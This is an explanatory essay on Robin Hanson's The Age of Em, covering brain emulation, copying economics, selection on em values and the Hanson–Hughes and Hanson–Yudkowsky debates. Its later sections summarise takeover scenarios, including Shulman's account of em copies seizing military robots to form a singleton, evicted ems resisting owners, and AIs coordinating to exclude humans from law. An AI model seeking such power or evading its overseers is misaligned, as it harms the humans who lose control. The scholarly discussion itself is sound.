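# The values of emulated minds in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em, and whether their world would be good

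## What an emulated mind is and what Hanson's book set out to do

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, forecasts a society in which most workers are software copies of human brains. Hanson calls such a copy an *em*, short for brain emulation. Each em is a computer model of one particular human brain and behaves as that person would. Hanson thinks ems could arrive within about a century, that they would displace humans in most jobs once they are cheap, and that their economy might double in size every few weeks. Most of the book concerns how ems would live. By his account, they would work most of the time for little more than it costs to run them, and most would be copies that end after a short task, but most would still think it good to be an em. Several reviewers found the prospect horrifying.

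Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University in Virginia. He has master's degrees in physics and philosophy and a doctorate in social science, and he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. This background helps to explain why his book covers both cooling pipes and marriage. The Age of Em came out in hardback on 1 June 2016. A revised paperback followed on 5 June 2018, with four new sections, 18% more text and 42% more citations.

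### How to make an em

Someone who wants to move a program from an old computer to a new one can watch what it does, guess how it works, and write a new program that behaves the same way. Or they can write an emulator, which is software that makes the new computer look like the old one to the program, and run the program unchanged. They don't need to know how the program works to write the emulator. An em is the result of taking this second approach with a brain. Hanson made the comparison in an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*.

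Emulating a brain starts with a scan detailed enough, in space and in chemistry, to capture which cells the brain contains and how they connect. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes the kind of scan that many people expect to come first, which destroys the brain. Technicians freeze the brain, record the neurons and other relevant parts layer by layer, along with their connections, and load the record into a computer. The emulation also needs a model for every type of brain cell, which gives the signals a cell sends out for any signals it takes in. Finally, it needs a computer that can run tens of billions of these cell models at once, quickly and cheaply.

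Hanson told Horgan that one can build an em by understanding how each cell type processes signals, without knowing why the brain works at higher levels of organisation. If he is right, a society could build artificial minds long before it understands how minds work. It could not redesign those minds much, because nobody would know which parts do what. Hanson allows for *mind tweaks*, small changes to an em's brain model that shift mood, focus or desire. Otherwise an em keeps the habits and wants of the person it is modelled on, and those wants come from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans". This is why he thinks that economics and psychology, which are sciences of human beings, apply to ems.

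Brain emulation researchers use "emulation" in a strict sense. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, follow Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 definition. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may catch the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report its absence. Hanson's forecast needs the strict kind, or something close to it, because an em is worth copying for its ability to handle work that its original never did.

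Whether an em would feel anything is a separate question, and Chalmers argues that it would. If a brain's neurons were replaced one at a time with devices that do exactly the same job, the person's behaviour would never change, so they would go on reporting the same experiences. If consciousness were missing at the end, it must either have vanished when one tiny component was replaced or have faded without the person noticing, and Chalmers finds both implausible. He is much less sure that the upload would be the same person as the original, and says he would hesitate before undergoing a destructive upload himself.

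Hanson mostly sets these puzzles aside, reasoning that people had debated them for decades while hardly anyone had worked out the social consequences. The economist Bryan Caplan complained at Econlib in 2016 that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". Setting the puzzles aside does little harm to a forecast of how ems would behave, since an em by definition acts as the person would. But it matters a great deal when judging whether the em world would be good, because if ems feel nothing then, on most views of welfare, no em's life goes well or badly.

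### Copying, speed and storage

Nearly everything odd about the em world comes from three things that are possible with a software mind but not with a biological one.

Anyone with blank hardware can copy an em. The new em has the same memories and mental habits as the old one, and the two diverge from then on. An employer could train one em for a job and then copy it to get a million trained workers. Hanson calls all the copies descended from one scanned human a *clan*, and he expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages.

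An em can also run at different speeds. A kilo-em thinks a thousand times faster than a human, and a milli-em a thousand times slower. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em for a calendar hour is roughly proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. An hour of experience therefore costs about the same at any speed in that range. A kilo-em, which is Hanson's typical working em, would live through a year in under nine hours of calendar time. He guesses that the whole em era might last a year or two by the calendar, which a kilo-em would experience as one or two thousand years, long enough for a culture to change.

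The operator of an em can stop it, store it and start it again. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, so an accident need erase no more than the last few minutes of an em's life. Being able to store and restart ems also means that little is lost by ending a copy on purpose. A *spur* is a copy made to do a short task and then ended or retired, where retirement means running on at a very slow and therefore very cheap speed. Hanson has spurs doing most of the work in the em economy, many of them on tasks of about an hour. He claims that ems would think of an ended spur as a part of themselves that they chose not to remember, and would not see its end as a death. But whoever steals a copy of an em can enslave it, torture it or extract its secrets, and he expects most ems to fear this.

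### Poor and miserable are different things

A *Malthusian wage*, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, is a wage that growing labour supply has pushed down to near the cost of sustaining a worker. For an em, that cost is mostly computer hardware, energy and cooling, and Hanson expects that cheap copying would bring almost all em wages close to it. He adds that most humans before the industrial era, and almost every animal that has ever lived, also lived near subsistence.

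Calling ems "poor" is misleading because it suggests the starving peasants of the past. Humans on subsistence wages go hungry because food is a large part of what subsistence costs, but once an em has paid for its hardware and power, pleasant surroundings cost almost nothing extra. Hanson writes that ems need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime or unexpected death, and describes them spending their leisure in virtual worlds of great comfort and beauty. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor suggests that one could just as plausibly describe ems as richer than people today but with high living expenses.

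An em on a Malthusian wage earns little more than its running costs, so it has little left over for anything that does not help it earn. Hanson therefore has ems working perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. Whether someone can have a good life on those terms depends on what they want from it, so the argument about the em world is largely about values.

### The method and the odds

Hanson assumes that brain emulations are cheap, then applies standard results from physics, computer science, economics and the other social sciences, topic by topic, to build a single consistent scenario. When one option looks clearly the most likely, he picks it. When several look about equally likely, he tends to pick the simplest to analyse, so he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. The scenario depends heavily on this assumption. He grants that strong global coordination could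 prevent the outcome he describes by restricting the copying of ems, though he thinks this would take a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage.

Hanson also gives odds, which Sandberg reproduces in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. Hanson puts the chance that the exact scenario comes true at much less than one in a thousand. He expects the analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without assuming they hold.

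These numbers are more modest than the book's tone. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Scott Alexander found it strange that a writer with no illusions of certainty would spend two pages on how people of the far future might swear. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, a trap psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Hanson defends the detail by saying he means the scenario as the centre of a cloud of similar ones, useful even when particular details turn out wrong. That is reasonable, but it makes the forecast hard to score, because "usefully informed" could cover a great deal.

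If the analysis is useful only when the key assumptions hold, the 10% and 30% figures imply that the assumptions have roughly a one in three chance of holding, though this is only a rough reading because both figures are minimums. Hanson thought a much lower probability was enough to justify the book. He told Horgan that the future deserves a hundred books, each about a scenario with at least a one percent chance of happening, and that his met this standard.

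Hanson's assumption that has aged worst is that when ems arrive, artificial intelligence written directly as software will be less than halfway to human-level abilities, which leaves a long period of high demand for em labour. By contrast, the LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* starts from the arrival of human-level AI and examines whether emulations could make it safer. Anyone who shares that outlook will think an em world much less likely than Hanson does. But the argument about em values is conditional on such a world arising, so a low probability does not refute it.

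### Where brain emulation stands

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Complete wiring diagrams, or *connectomes*, exist only for small animals: the roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, and the fruit fly. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

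The cost of mapping each neuron has nonetheless fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original roundworm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Recording what neurons do in a living brain is harder. The most complete recordings so far capture about 80% of a zebrafish larva's neurons at once and about half of a roundworm's. They last minutes to hours, and most are too slow to catch individual spikes.

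In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks, grooms its head, turns towards a smell and feeds, and announced that it had uploaded a fly. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, examined which parts of such models come from measurement, using a fly-brain model that Kristin Scott's group at Berkeley published in 2024. The modellers took the connections between neurons, and the number of contacts each pair shares, from a map of 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A separate machine-learning system predicted which transmitter each synapse uses. The modellers gave every neuron the same firing threshold, time constant and membrane resistance, since nobody can measure these cell by cell.

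This simple model still made testable predictions. Switching on its sugar-sensing neurons sent activity through the network to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, as happens when a fly touches something sweet. Researchers tested the model in living flies by using light to activate the cells it had identified, and only some of its predictions held. The result is meaningful, but the model falls well short of an em of a fly. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, says that no validated working model of any brain exists, even for animals with a few hundred neurons.

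Hanson argues that how the transition to ems unfolds depends on which of the three technologies they require (computers, scans and cell models) comes last. If computers come last, people see ems coming and many can take part. If cell models come last, ems arrive as a surprise. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations on large computing clusters already approach the scale of a human brain, with simplified neurons, and that mapping a mammal's brain is difficult but not fundamentally limited. Working out how cells behave from how they look remains unsolved. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore favours a surprise, but only weakly, because scans of human tissue still cover only one cubic millimetre.

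### Two disputes about the future

*Value drift* is change over time in what a population, lineage or culture cares about. People tend to see the differences between their values and their ancestors' as moral progress. Hanson thinks these differences come more from people adapting to new circumstances. He expects ems to drift towards work, honour, hierarchy and religion, and away from leisure, sharing and variety, a direction many of his readers dislike.

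The other dispute concerns *foom*, a sudden local takeoff in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who used to write on Hanson's blog, thought this was a serious danger. If it happened, that system's goals would determine the future, and the competition among many ems that Hanson analyses would hardly matter. Hanson thinks the em economy would double many times before human-level AI software appeared, and that such software would then be quite unlikely to "explode in one small place" and take over.

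The debate over Hanson's forecast assumes for the sake of argument that ems will exist, since otherwise they would have no values to argue about. The two main questions are whether ems would have the values he predicts and whether a world full of people with those values would be good.

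## The 1994 essay on how copying would change human values

Hanson first worked out what ems would value in an essay for the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*, more than twenty years before *The Age of Em*. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) calls ems "uploads" and argues that once people can copy themselves, a population's values will quickly shift towards those of whoever is most willing to be copied. This can happen without anyone changing their mind, because the people who are willing multiply until everyone else is a small minority.

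### Why human values lag behind

Hanson starts with ordinary human reproduction. How many children people have depends on their values and their wealth. Wealth per person has risen for the past few centuries, but that is only about a dozen generations. If children inherit their parents' values, through genes or upbringing, then the values that lead to the most descendants should spread until the population is as large as its technology can support. On this view, Europe's low birth rates are a temporary result of rapid change. Hanson gives the Hutterites, an American religious community whose families averaged nine children for a century, as an example of a group that could one day dominate.

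For support he cites *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990), by the economists Ingemar Hansson (not Robin Hanson) and Charles Stuart. The paper mathematically models natural selection acting on preferences in an economy where the size of the population depends on what people choose. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximize biological fitness given their resources, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. People in the model act as if they cared about the welfare per person of every later generation as much as that of their own.

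*Natural selection and saving* (Collins, 2013) argues that selection would lead people to save at the rate that gives the highest steady level of consumption across generations, but people in rich Western countries save far less. Hanson could reply that modern savers, like modern parents, are out of equilibrium. That may be true, but then present-day behaviour can't do much to confirm the model. A more useful result for Hanson is that the selected preferences depend on the environment. Harsh places, for instance, select for people who like to work and accumulate. Hanson's essay applies the same reasoning to an environment that no human has lived in.

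Hanson thinks the world now changes too fast for selection among humans to catch up. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, the economists Robson and Robalino (2025) also look to the distant past, treating hunting and gathering as the setting that refined human patience and attitudes to risk. Hanson adds that if economic growth keeps accelerating, it should soon outpace the fastest rate at which people can have babies. Wealth per person would then have to rise until someone built artificial wombs or raw materials or new knowledge ran short.

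### The contract lawyer

A copied adult does not have to spend time on upbringing or training, so the em population could grow as fast as factories can build hardware and somebody can pay for it.

Hanson illustrates the economics of copying with an em who practises contract law and doesn't mind either way whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would start from scratch while she kept her job, her spouse and her painting. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages, plus the income from any starting wealth, would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy doesn't need any starting wealth, because it can borrow the price of its brain and body, repay the loan from its earnings and still be glad to exist. If the lawyer has feelings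 about copies, such as enjoying their company or disliking the competition, they lower or raise the income at which she will agree.

She has no reason to stop at one copy. Each new copy adds a lawyer to the market and lowers the wage a little, and she keeps making copies until the wage reaches her minimum. Suppose, using invented numbers, that contract work pays 100 units a year, that she needs 30, and that a rival lawyer needs 60. Both make copies until the wage falls to 60. The rival then stops, but she continues until it falls to 30. By then the rival has left the trade or is working for less than the 60 that would make it worthwhile, and most contract lawyers are copies of the woman who needed 30.

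Hanson concludes that even a few such ems would drive the wage down close to the lowest any of them would accept, as long as there were too many to conspire to keep it high. The trade would employ more lawyers than before, but many of the original ones would lose their jobs. If no em had trained for a trade, one would borrow money to learn it and then make copies of itself.

Hanson does expect some obstacles to copies taking over jobs. Workers learn most jobs from colleagues, which takes time. Early ems would have poor bodies, so human janitors would keep their jobs longer than human programmers. Copies of one person also think alike, which is a handicap in creative work but may help in contract law, where many standardised workers could build a reputation.

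### How fast a lineage can take over

A constructed example, not from Hanson's essay, shows how quickly this could change a population. Two lineages of ems start with one member each. One doubles every month and the other every two months. After a year, the faster lineage has 4,096 members and the slower one has 64, so the faster lineage makes up more than 98% of the total. After two years, it outnumbers the slower one by 4,096 to 1. No em has changed its values, but the mix of values in the population has changed dramatically.

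Humans can do the same thing, but slowly. If Hutterite couples had nine children each and all of them stayed in the community, while couples in an equally large group of neighbours had two, the Hutterites would need nearly three generations to outnumber their neighbours 64 to 1.

The example leaves out the investors who, in Hanson's account, pay for most of the hardware and speed up selection. An investor who lends a copy the price of its hardware wants to be repaid, so she looks for the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values. People might also try to alter values directly, with the equivalent of drugs or even torture, rerunning each experiment from the same starting point. Hanson does not advocate this, and suspects human values already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

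As wages fell, selection would favour capable people "who value life even when life is hard", and the values of a few early ems would soon dominate. These wages are per product, so a fast worker can undercut others and still earn a reasonable amount per hour.

### What selection would favour

Hanson expects copying to select for more than a willingness to work for little. Because ems can buy copies directly, he expects many rounds of copying to favour whatever values give a lineage the greatest long-run financial return. Ems reluctant to copy themselves would fall behind. Those who copied themselves wildly, just because they liked having many copies, would lead for a while and then lose out in both wealth and numbers.

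For the same reason, he doesn't expect ems to become as poor as possible. Leisure that makes someone work better is a good investment, and a lineage that gave it up would lose money. Selection would remove "frills", meaning consumption that does not contribute in proportion to long-run productivity. If friendship, rest and play make people more productive, ems would keep them, so we can't tell from the selection argument alone how much of an ordinary human life would survive.

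Hanson also expects copying to change attitudes to death. Suppose a copy made for some project might earn a huge return, but will most likely fail, run out of money and lose its hardware. Many people would refuse to make the copy because they dislike the prospect of such a death. Others might feel that a failed copy loses only its experiences since the split, much as someone who drinks too much at a party loses the memory of the evening. They would take more of the worthwhile gambles, so their lineages would grow faster. The ems in Hanson's 2016 book see the end of a spur as this kind of memory loss.

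A mind could be calm about the end of one copy and still be careful about the lineage as a whole. In a footnote, Hanson suggests that selection would favour roughly logarithmic attitudes to short-term gains and losses, so that losing half one's wealth hurts as much as doubling it helps. A lineage with these preferences would readily risk one copy but almost never risk everything.

Hanson (1997), in the mailing-list post *Evolved Preferences*, reported similar results from a paper by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley. They found that asexual reproduction selects for investors with logarithmic preferences and the greatest possible patience, while sexual reproduction selects for less patience. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, calculates that natural selection should lead people to discount the future by half per generation, or about 2% a year.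 The model differs from Hansson and Stuart's partly by allowing for sex. A child shares only half of its parent's genes, but a copy inherits everything, so this reason for impatience disappears in a lineage of ems.

Hanson thinks the wish to have children is perhaps the hardest value to change, but selection would work against it. Early em technology probably couldn't create a baby's brain or model how a child's brain develops. Even once that became possible, raising a child would usually be a worse investment than copying a trained adult.

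The novelist David Brin questioned how general this is in a comment on Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, an exchange in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* between Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes. Brin compared Hanson's em world to the early seas, where simple conditions favour creatures that spawn in vast numbers, while more complex conditions on land favoured animals that invest heavily in a few young. If people designed the em world to be complex and somewhat dangerous, with safe places for childhood, careful parenting might be an advantage. Brin is right that the result depends on the environment. But young minds would have to be worth more than they cost to raise, and trained adults can also offer new perspectives at lower cost.

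### Where wages stop falling

Hanson describes two limits on the growth of the em population. It reaches a *values limit* when almost no capable, versatile em thinks copies are worth making at the prevailing wage. It reaches a *subsistence limit* when ems can't live on any less, because a lower standard of living would reduce their productivity so much that they couldn't afford even that. The invented example has a values limit. The wage stops falling at 30 because no lawyer will take less, even if one could survive on 15.

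Hanson agrees that if people's values stayed as they are, they would limit the growth, since few people who would make productive ems would work at subsistence wages. But that limit lasts only until one capable person is willing to accept less, because her copies can fill the trade. This answers the objection that most people would hate to live like an em, since most people can refuse without affecting the outcome much.

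The answer depends on the most willing people being scanned, and early on they might not be. Hanson says that if scanning is expensive compared with copying, the first ems could gain so much experience that billions of copies of a few dozen people fill almost every job. He adds that many of the first ems might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, if the law made it easier to experiment on their brains. The dominant values would then partly reflect who happened to be scanned first.

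### Whether copies keep their values

Selection changes a population only if offspring resemble their parents. The argument is weaker for humans, because they also pick up values from friends, schools and books. Hanson replies that people's openness to outside ideas can evolve too, so culture could not block selection indefinitely. Rogers is more cautious, saying that a model without culture will predict less well where culture matters, though perhaps only slightly. The problem is much smaller for ems, since a copy starts with all the values of its original.

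The values of copies are less certain after the split. Hanson expects an em in a family of a million copies to try especially hard to be different, including in its values. He compares this to identical twins, who he says differ more if they live together than if they grow up apart, though he gives no source. Such drift would weaken selection, since a lineage that begins hard-working may not stay that way.

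But selection also needs variation, and exact copying can't produce a value that none of the scanned people had. As Hanson says, once copies of the most willing few have filled the economy, any further change depends on how far their values can drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. His claim that em values might evolve "very fast indeed" is therefore more convincing for the initial sorting than for later changes.

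A clan could also suppress drift on purpose. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests ending each copy after a short period and replacing it with a fresh one from the same saved state, so that any number of workers keep the same tested motives. He thinks competition would favour lineages whose members willingly sacrifice themselves like this. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson objected that copies adapt to different tasks and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn, so a clan that keeps resetting its workers would innovate less. He expected much milder selection, for people who peacefully accept an end they agreed to before being copied.

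Giulio Prisco, another commentator on the 2007 debate, doubted that there would be separate lineages. He expected minds to merge and to paste memories into one another. If they did, inheritance would become too tangled for Hanson's argument to work. The essay doesn't cover this case, because Hanson thinks the em era would be over once people could merge copies or split off parts of minds.

### Whether governments could stop it

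Selection on this scale also requires people to be free to copy themselves. Hanson expected voters to react badly to competition from "machine-people" with strange values, and to demand bans. He thought that without a world government or strong treaties, a ban would only delay ems until another country developed them.

Hughes thought Hanson was overlooking what laws could do. In the debate he proposed limits on em reproduction, a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and a rule that ems must spend at least 30% of their computing time on unpaid personal enrichment. He argued that if competition selects for drones, a society can create selection pressures of its own.

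Hanson replied that raising em wages far above the cost of hardware would mean preventing most ems from existing, and that stopping selection would also require severe limits on the number of copies of each person. In his example, hardware for one em costs $1 a year, regulation has raised the legal wage to $100, and an em called John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. If he obeys the law, they cost him $1 million a year. If he secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself, they cost $10,000 plus whatever it takes to hide the computers, and the copies are unlikely to complain. To catch him, a government might have to inspect every computer that could run ems efficiently, or else estimate accurately how many workers each product needs. It would also have to prevent "free wage zones" abroad, which Hanson and Hughes agreed would take global governance.

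They disagreed about whether such enforcement was realistic. Hughes expected surveillance to become cheap, as it would for speeding if every car carried a tracker, and thought voters could then decide how much of it they wanted. Hanson doubted that any regulation could raise em wages more than about tenfold, say from $1 to $10 a year. In his example, Smith is tempted to cheat by the gap between the legal wage and the cost of hardware. With a legal wage of $2, he would save only $10,000 a year by cheating, so a modest rule would be easier to enforce but would change less. Shulman adds that countries would compete, and if economies can double within weeks, a country that allows the most productive kinds of em could soon overpower countries that don't. So coordination seems unlikely to succeed, but the economics of copying doesn't rule it out.

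### Who would gain

Hanson thought that politicians who felt they had to act should tax ems and their copies, and give the money to those who would otherwise lose out. The economy would grow more slowly than with no tax, but faster than with no ems. Human wages would fall along with em wages, but total wealth would rise, and a person with shares in firms that lend to ems could stop working and still get richer. For this to happen, ems would have to repay their loans, and people would have to invest widely enough not to depend on their own ability to earn, which he admitted many might not do. He claimed only that it was possible to make almost everyone better off, and noted that political systems had often failed to make such deals.

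Hanson argued that delay would make matters worse. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, so the first ems would gain a bigger lead when they arrived, and the transition would be more sudden.

As for the ems themselves, Hanson says that people who choose to be copied show that they prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one, as parents prefer the expense of children to a life of leisure. In one way his argument is stronger for ems than for parents, because the person being copied shares all of the copy's values and so can judge well whether it will like its life. But the argument covers only people who agree to be copied, so it leaves out stolen copies.

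Hughes had called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). Hanson protested that his essay was mainly a forecast and assumed light regulation only as a baseline. In *Disagreement Case Study*, a 2007 blog post about the exchange, he conceded that his writing might carry a subtext he was not aware of.

When Hughes called for redistribution from rich to poor, Hanson asked who the poor were. A heavily copied em is poor as an individual, but its clan may be rich. Humans would have much higher incomes than ems, but also much higher living costs. If each copy is counted separately, a tax on ems would take from the poor to give to the relatively rich. Hughes said he could support a roughly equal society without settling this, but agreed that whether to treat a clan as one rich person or a huge number of poor ones was a serious problem. He suggested a legislature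 with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies.

Hanson's list of the poor included ems that regulation would prevent from existing, and this was his deepest disagreement with Hughes. Hughes held that only existing people have rights, so limits on copying do not wrong the ems they prevent from existing. Hanson thought that creating someone with a life worth living is morally good. Any policy that greatly raised em wages would prevent vast numbers of ems from existing, and he thought this must count against it, though not necessarily decisively. Hughes asked whether this committed him to the "repugnant conclusion", the claim that a huge population of less happy people can be better than a smaller, happier one because its total happiness is greater. Hanson answered that the conclusion had never seemed repugnant to him.

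## Disputes over emulations and descendants' values before the book, 2004 to 2014

Hanson's debate with Hughes was about wages and laws in a world of rival firms and countries. A year later, in late 2008, he had to defend the assumption that rivals would still exist once ems arrived. He and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about whether one AI project could pull so far ahead that its creation would control the future. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts, some of the comments, and guest posts by Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. Hanson brought in ems because they were the kind of machine intelligence he understood best. The two men were soon arguing about who would own the em economy and whether it would matter what the owners wanted.

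### Takeoff, briefly

Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to do AI research could keep using its improvements to get better at improving itself. Computing power per dollar had been doubling every eighteen months with humans doing the research, so he asked what would happen once computers did it. He also pointed out that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains and have only about four times the volume, yet humans are vastly more powerful, and that an AI might suddenly get a thousand times more hardware.

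Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and did not take over anything. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Humans gained an enormous lead over chimpanzees, who could not copy human innovations, but the first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. Hanson expected innovations from AI projects to leak to others in the same way.

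### A race to build the first em

In his post "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson described how this would work with ems. Once a project with a one percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try, and most would fail within a decade. He could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted the winner would be much more than a year ahead. The winner would then try to make its em cheaper, cutting corners while checking that it stayed sane. He expected the first few tenfold cost reductions to come easily and the rest slowly. The firm would start selling ems once they cost well below some profession's wages. Its shareholders might make trillions, and its home country might dominate the world as Britain once did. But he couldn't see how the leader could take over without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

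He had called these emulations "bots". In the comments he suggested "ems" instead, and Yudkowsky agreed to use it.

Yudkowsky thought that ems belonged to the human family and that an economy of them would be "just more of the same but faster". He objected to the claim that engineers could cut the cost of running ems by several factors of ten without understanding how the software worked. If they did understand it, he said, they could also upgrade the ems. Hanson answered that the savings were relative to a first emulation that would probably copy far more detail than it needed. His forecast of em values only works if ems remain recognisably human. If people learn how to redesign ems by making them cheaper to run, the em era may be too short for those values to matter.

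### Shulman's equation

Shulman argued in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that even ordinary human ems could produce a takeoff. Once a project could run an em engineer for less than the cost of hiring a human one, it would need only computers. A government could give it a large share of the nation's server farms, and millions of em researchers could start work at once. A private firm could earn the money for hardware by selling music, games and books online without revealing that ems had made them.

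He puts this into a small model. Let s be the researcher-years spent so far on improving em design, h the project's hardware, and e the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. New research then accumulates at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

where e depends on how much research the project has already done. Shulman says that steady doubling requires a very particular e for any given h, and that with ten times the hardware one would get an immediate explosion.

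If e rises in proportion to s, doubling the research doubles the number of ems each machine can run, and s doubles at regular intervals. If each doubling takes a year on the original hardware, it takes about five weeks on ten times as much. If e rises only with the square root of s, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If e rises with the square of s, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and s becomes infinite in a finite time in the model.

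Adding hardware speeds up all of these paths by the same factor but doesn't change their shape. So the equation alone doesn't support Shulman's claim that a large hardware base turns diminishing returns into an explosion. That depends on e, which he doesn't estimate. He does say that a few thousand humans would still have been making good progress when ems became cheap, so millions of better researchers should make much more. This makes a big burst of progress plausible, but not how long it would last clear. A burst might still be enough to leave every rival behind.

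Hanson thought the argument contained "a basic economic confusion", because a firm that puts its ems to work on research gives up the rent it could have charged for them, so they are not really cheap to the firm. Yudkowsky replied that the leader gets its ems "wholesale instead of retail" and that this advantage compounds. Hanson answered that if buying from yourself were such an advantage, firms would want to join large cooperatives whose members bought from each other, but conglomerates usually do worse than smaller firms. Shulman replied that while only one firm knows how to make cheap ems, it gets a far higher return on research than anyone else, and it might lose its monopoly if it sold the technology.

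Hanson is right that the ems are not free, but a firm will keep them for its own use if their research is worth more to it than the rent it could get for them. The main question is therefore how long the firm can keep the secret, which economic theory can't settle. Shulman noted that militaries have kept many secrets for long periods when the people involved supported the organisation's aims.

### Whose values the copies would carry

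Shulman then argued that copying could produce such people. The leading project could scan a few experts who shared an ideology and have millions of workers who, at first, had exactly the same aims. He called this a way to build cartels with "an utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale". A government could go further by scanning only capable people it trusted, testing copies of them to destruction, and regularly resetting the working copies to prevent value drift. The ems would improve themselves, take over military robots and extend their control over the planet. This would create a *singleton*, a single power with no rivals, that had the national project's values.

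Hanson thought that for-profit projects would choose people for their sanity as ems and their earning power, and that such people were unlikely to be pathologically loyal. He noted that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He granted that an economically powerful Stalin might run a project of the kind Shulman described. Shulman answered that social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might run one too, if they thought the alternative was unrestrained competition that used up the unclaimed resources of space.

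They also disagreed about whether the strong would have reason to leave others alone. Hanson expected self-interest to restrain the rich and powerful, as it always had. Shulman said that people usually refrain from abusing outsiders partly because they can trade with them or tax them, and that this reason disappears when outsiders' labour earns less than it costs to keep them alive. Hanson said that Shulman's comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". He saw ems as like any other technology that displaces competitors through lower costs, and thought extinction was relevant only to people already imagining a war. Miller sided with Shulman, arguing that war is rare today because it is mostly unprofitable, and that people fight more when it is profitable.

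Yudkowsky thought it historically unrealistic that humans could stay dominant for more than a week over ems who were smarter, faster and more numerous and had all the usual human drives. Hanson asked what kind of social science implied that a poor majority must immediately exterminate a rich few.

Shulman answered in another post, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", which describes millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all specialists in one programming language and running on Google's servers. A new language replaces theirs. Retraining every Alice would be wasteful, so an investor pays for one em, Bob, to learn the new language and then copies him. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, and Google is about to evict them. They know this, and that most other ems can expect the same fate. Shulman asks whether they would accept eviction or use politics and violence to take what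 they need from the owners of capital.

If the Alices resist, humans who live on their investments are likely to lose them. If the owners can make whole lineages of ems accept eviction, somebody can use the same control to build an obedient army of ems and rule the world. So Shulman doubts that humans could live safely on their capital while ems stayed divided and competitive.

Hanson later thought that selection would favour people who peacefully accept an end they agreed to before being copied, which would partly solve the problem. If Alice agreed in advance to stop when her skills went out of date, no owner would need the power to make her obey every order. But humans who lived on their investments would then depend on almost every lineage keeping that agreement for as long as the em economy lasted.

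### What each man would count as a loss

Early in the debate, Hanson listed factors that make one competitor dominate the rest, and initially called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let this happen. Yudkowsky objected that he used the word for an AI's ultimate values and behaviour, so a mind more powerful than any other could be quite friendly if it didn't kill people or tell them what to do. Hanson reworded the sentence but kept looking for ways to stop anyone getting too far ahead, such as shared standards and leaky information, while Yudkowsky wanted to know what the winner would care about.

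Yudkowsky later described Hanson as seeming to approve of a future in which many AIs with arbitrary motives did most of the solar system's productive work. In Yudkowsky's account of Hanson's view, humans would be safe because the AIs would live under a legal system descended from today's, and would fear losing its protection if they violated humans' legal rights. Yudkowsky had also claimed that an economy of genuinely selfish people would fall apart or need vastly more policing. Hanson replied that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures cooperate, and that a society of them might have to spend more on policing, but not vastly more. Yudkowsky answered that AIs would have no trouble coordinating to cut "the legacy humans" out of their legal systems, so he also feared a takeoff in which many AIs advanced together.

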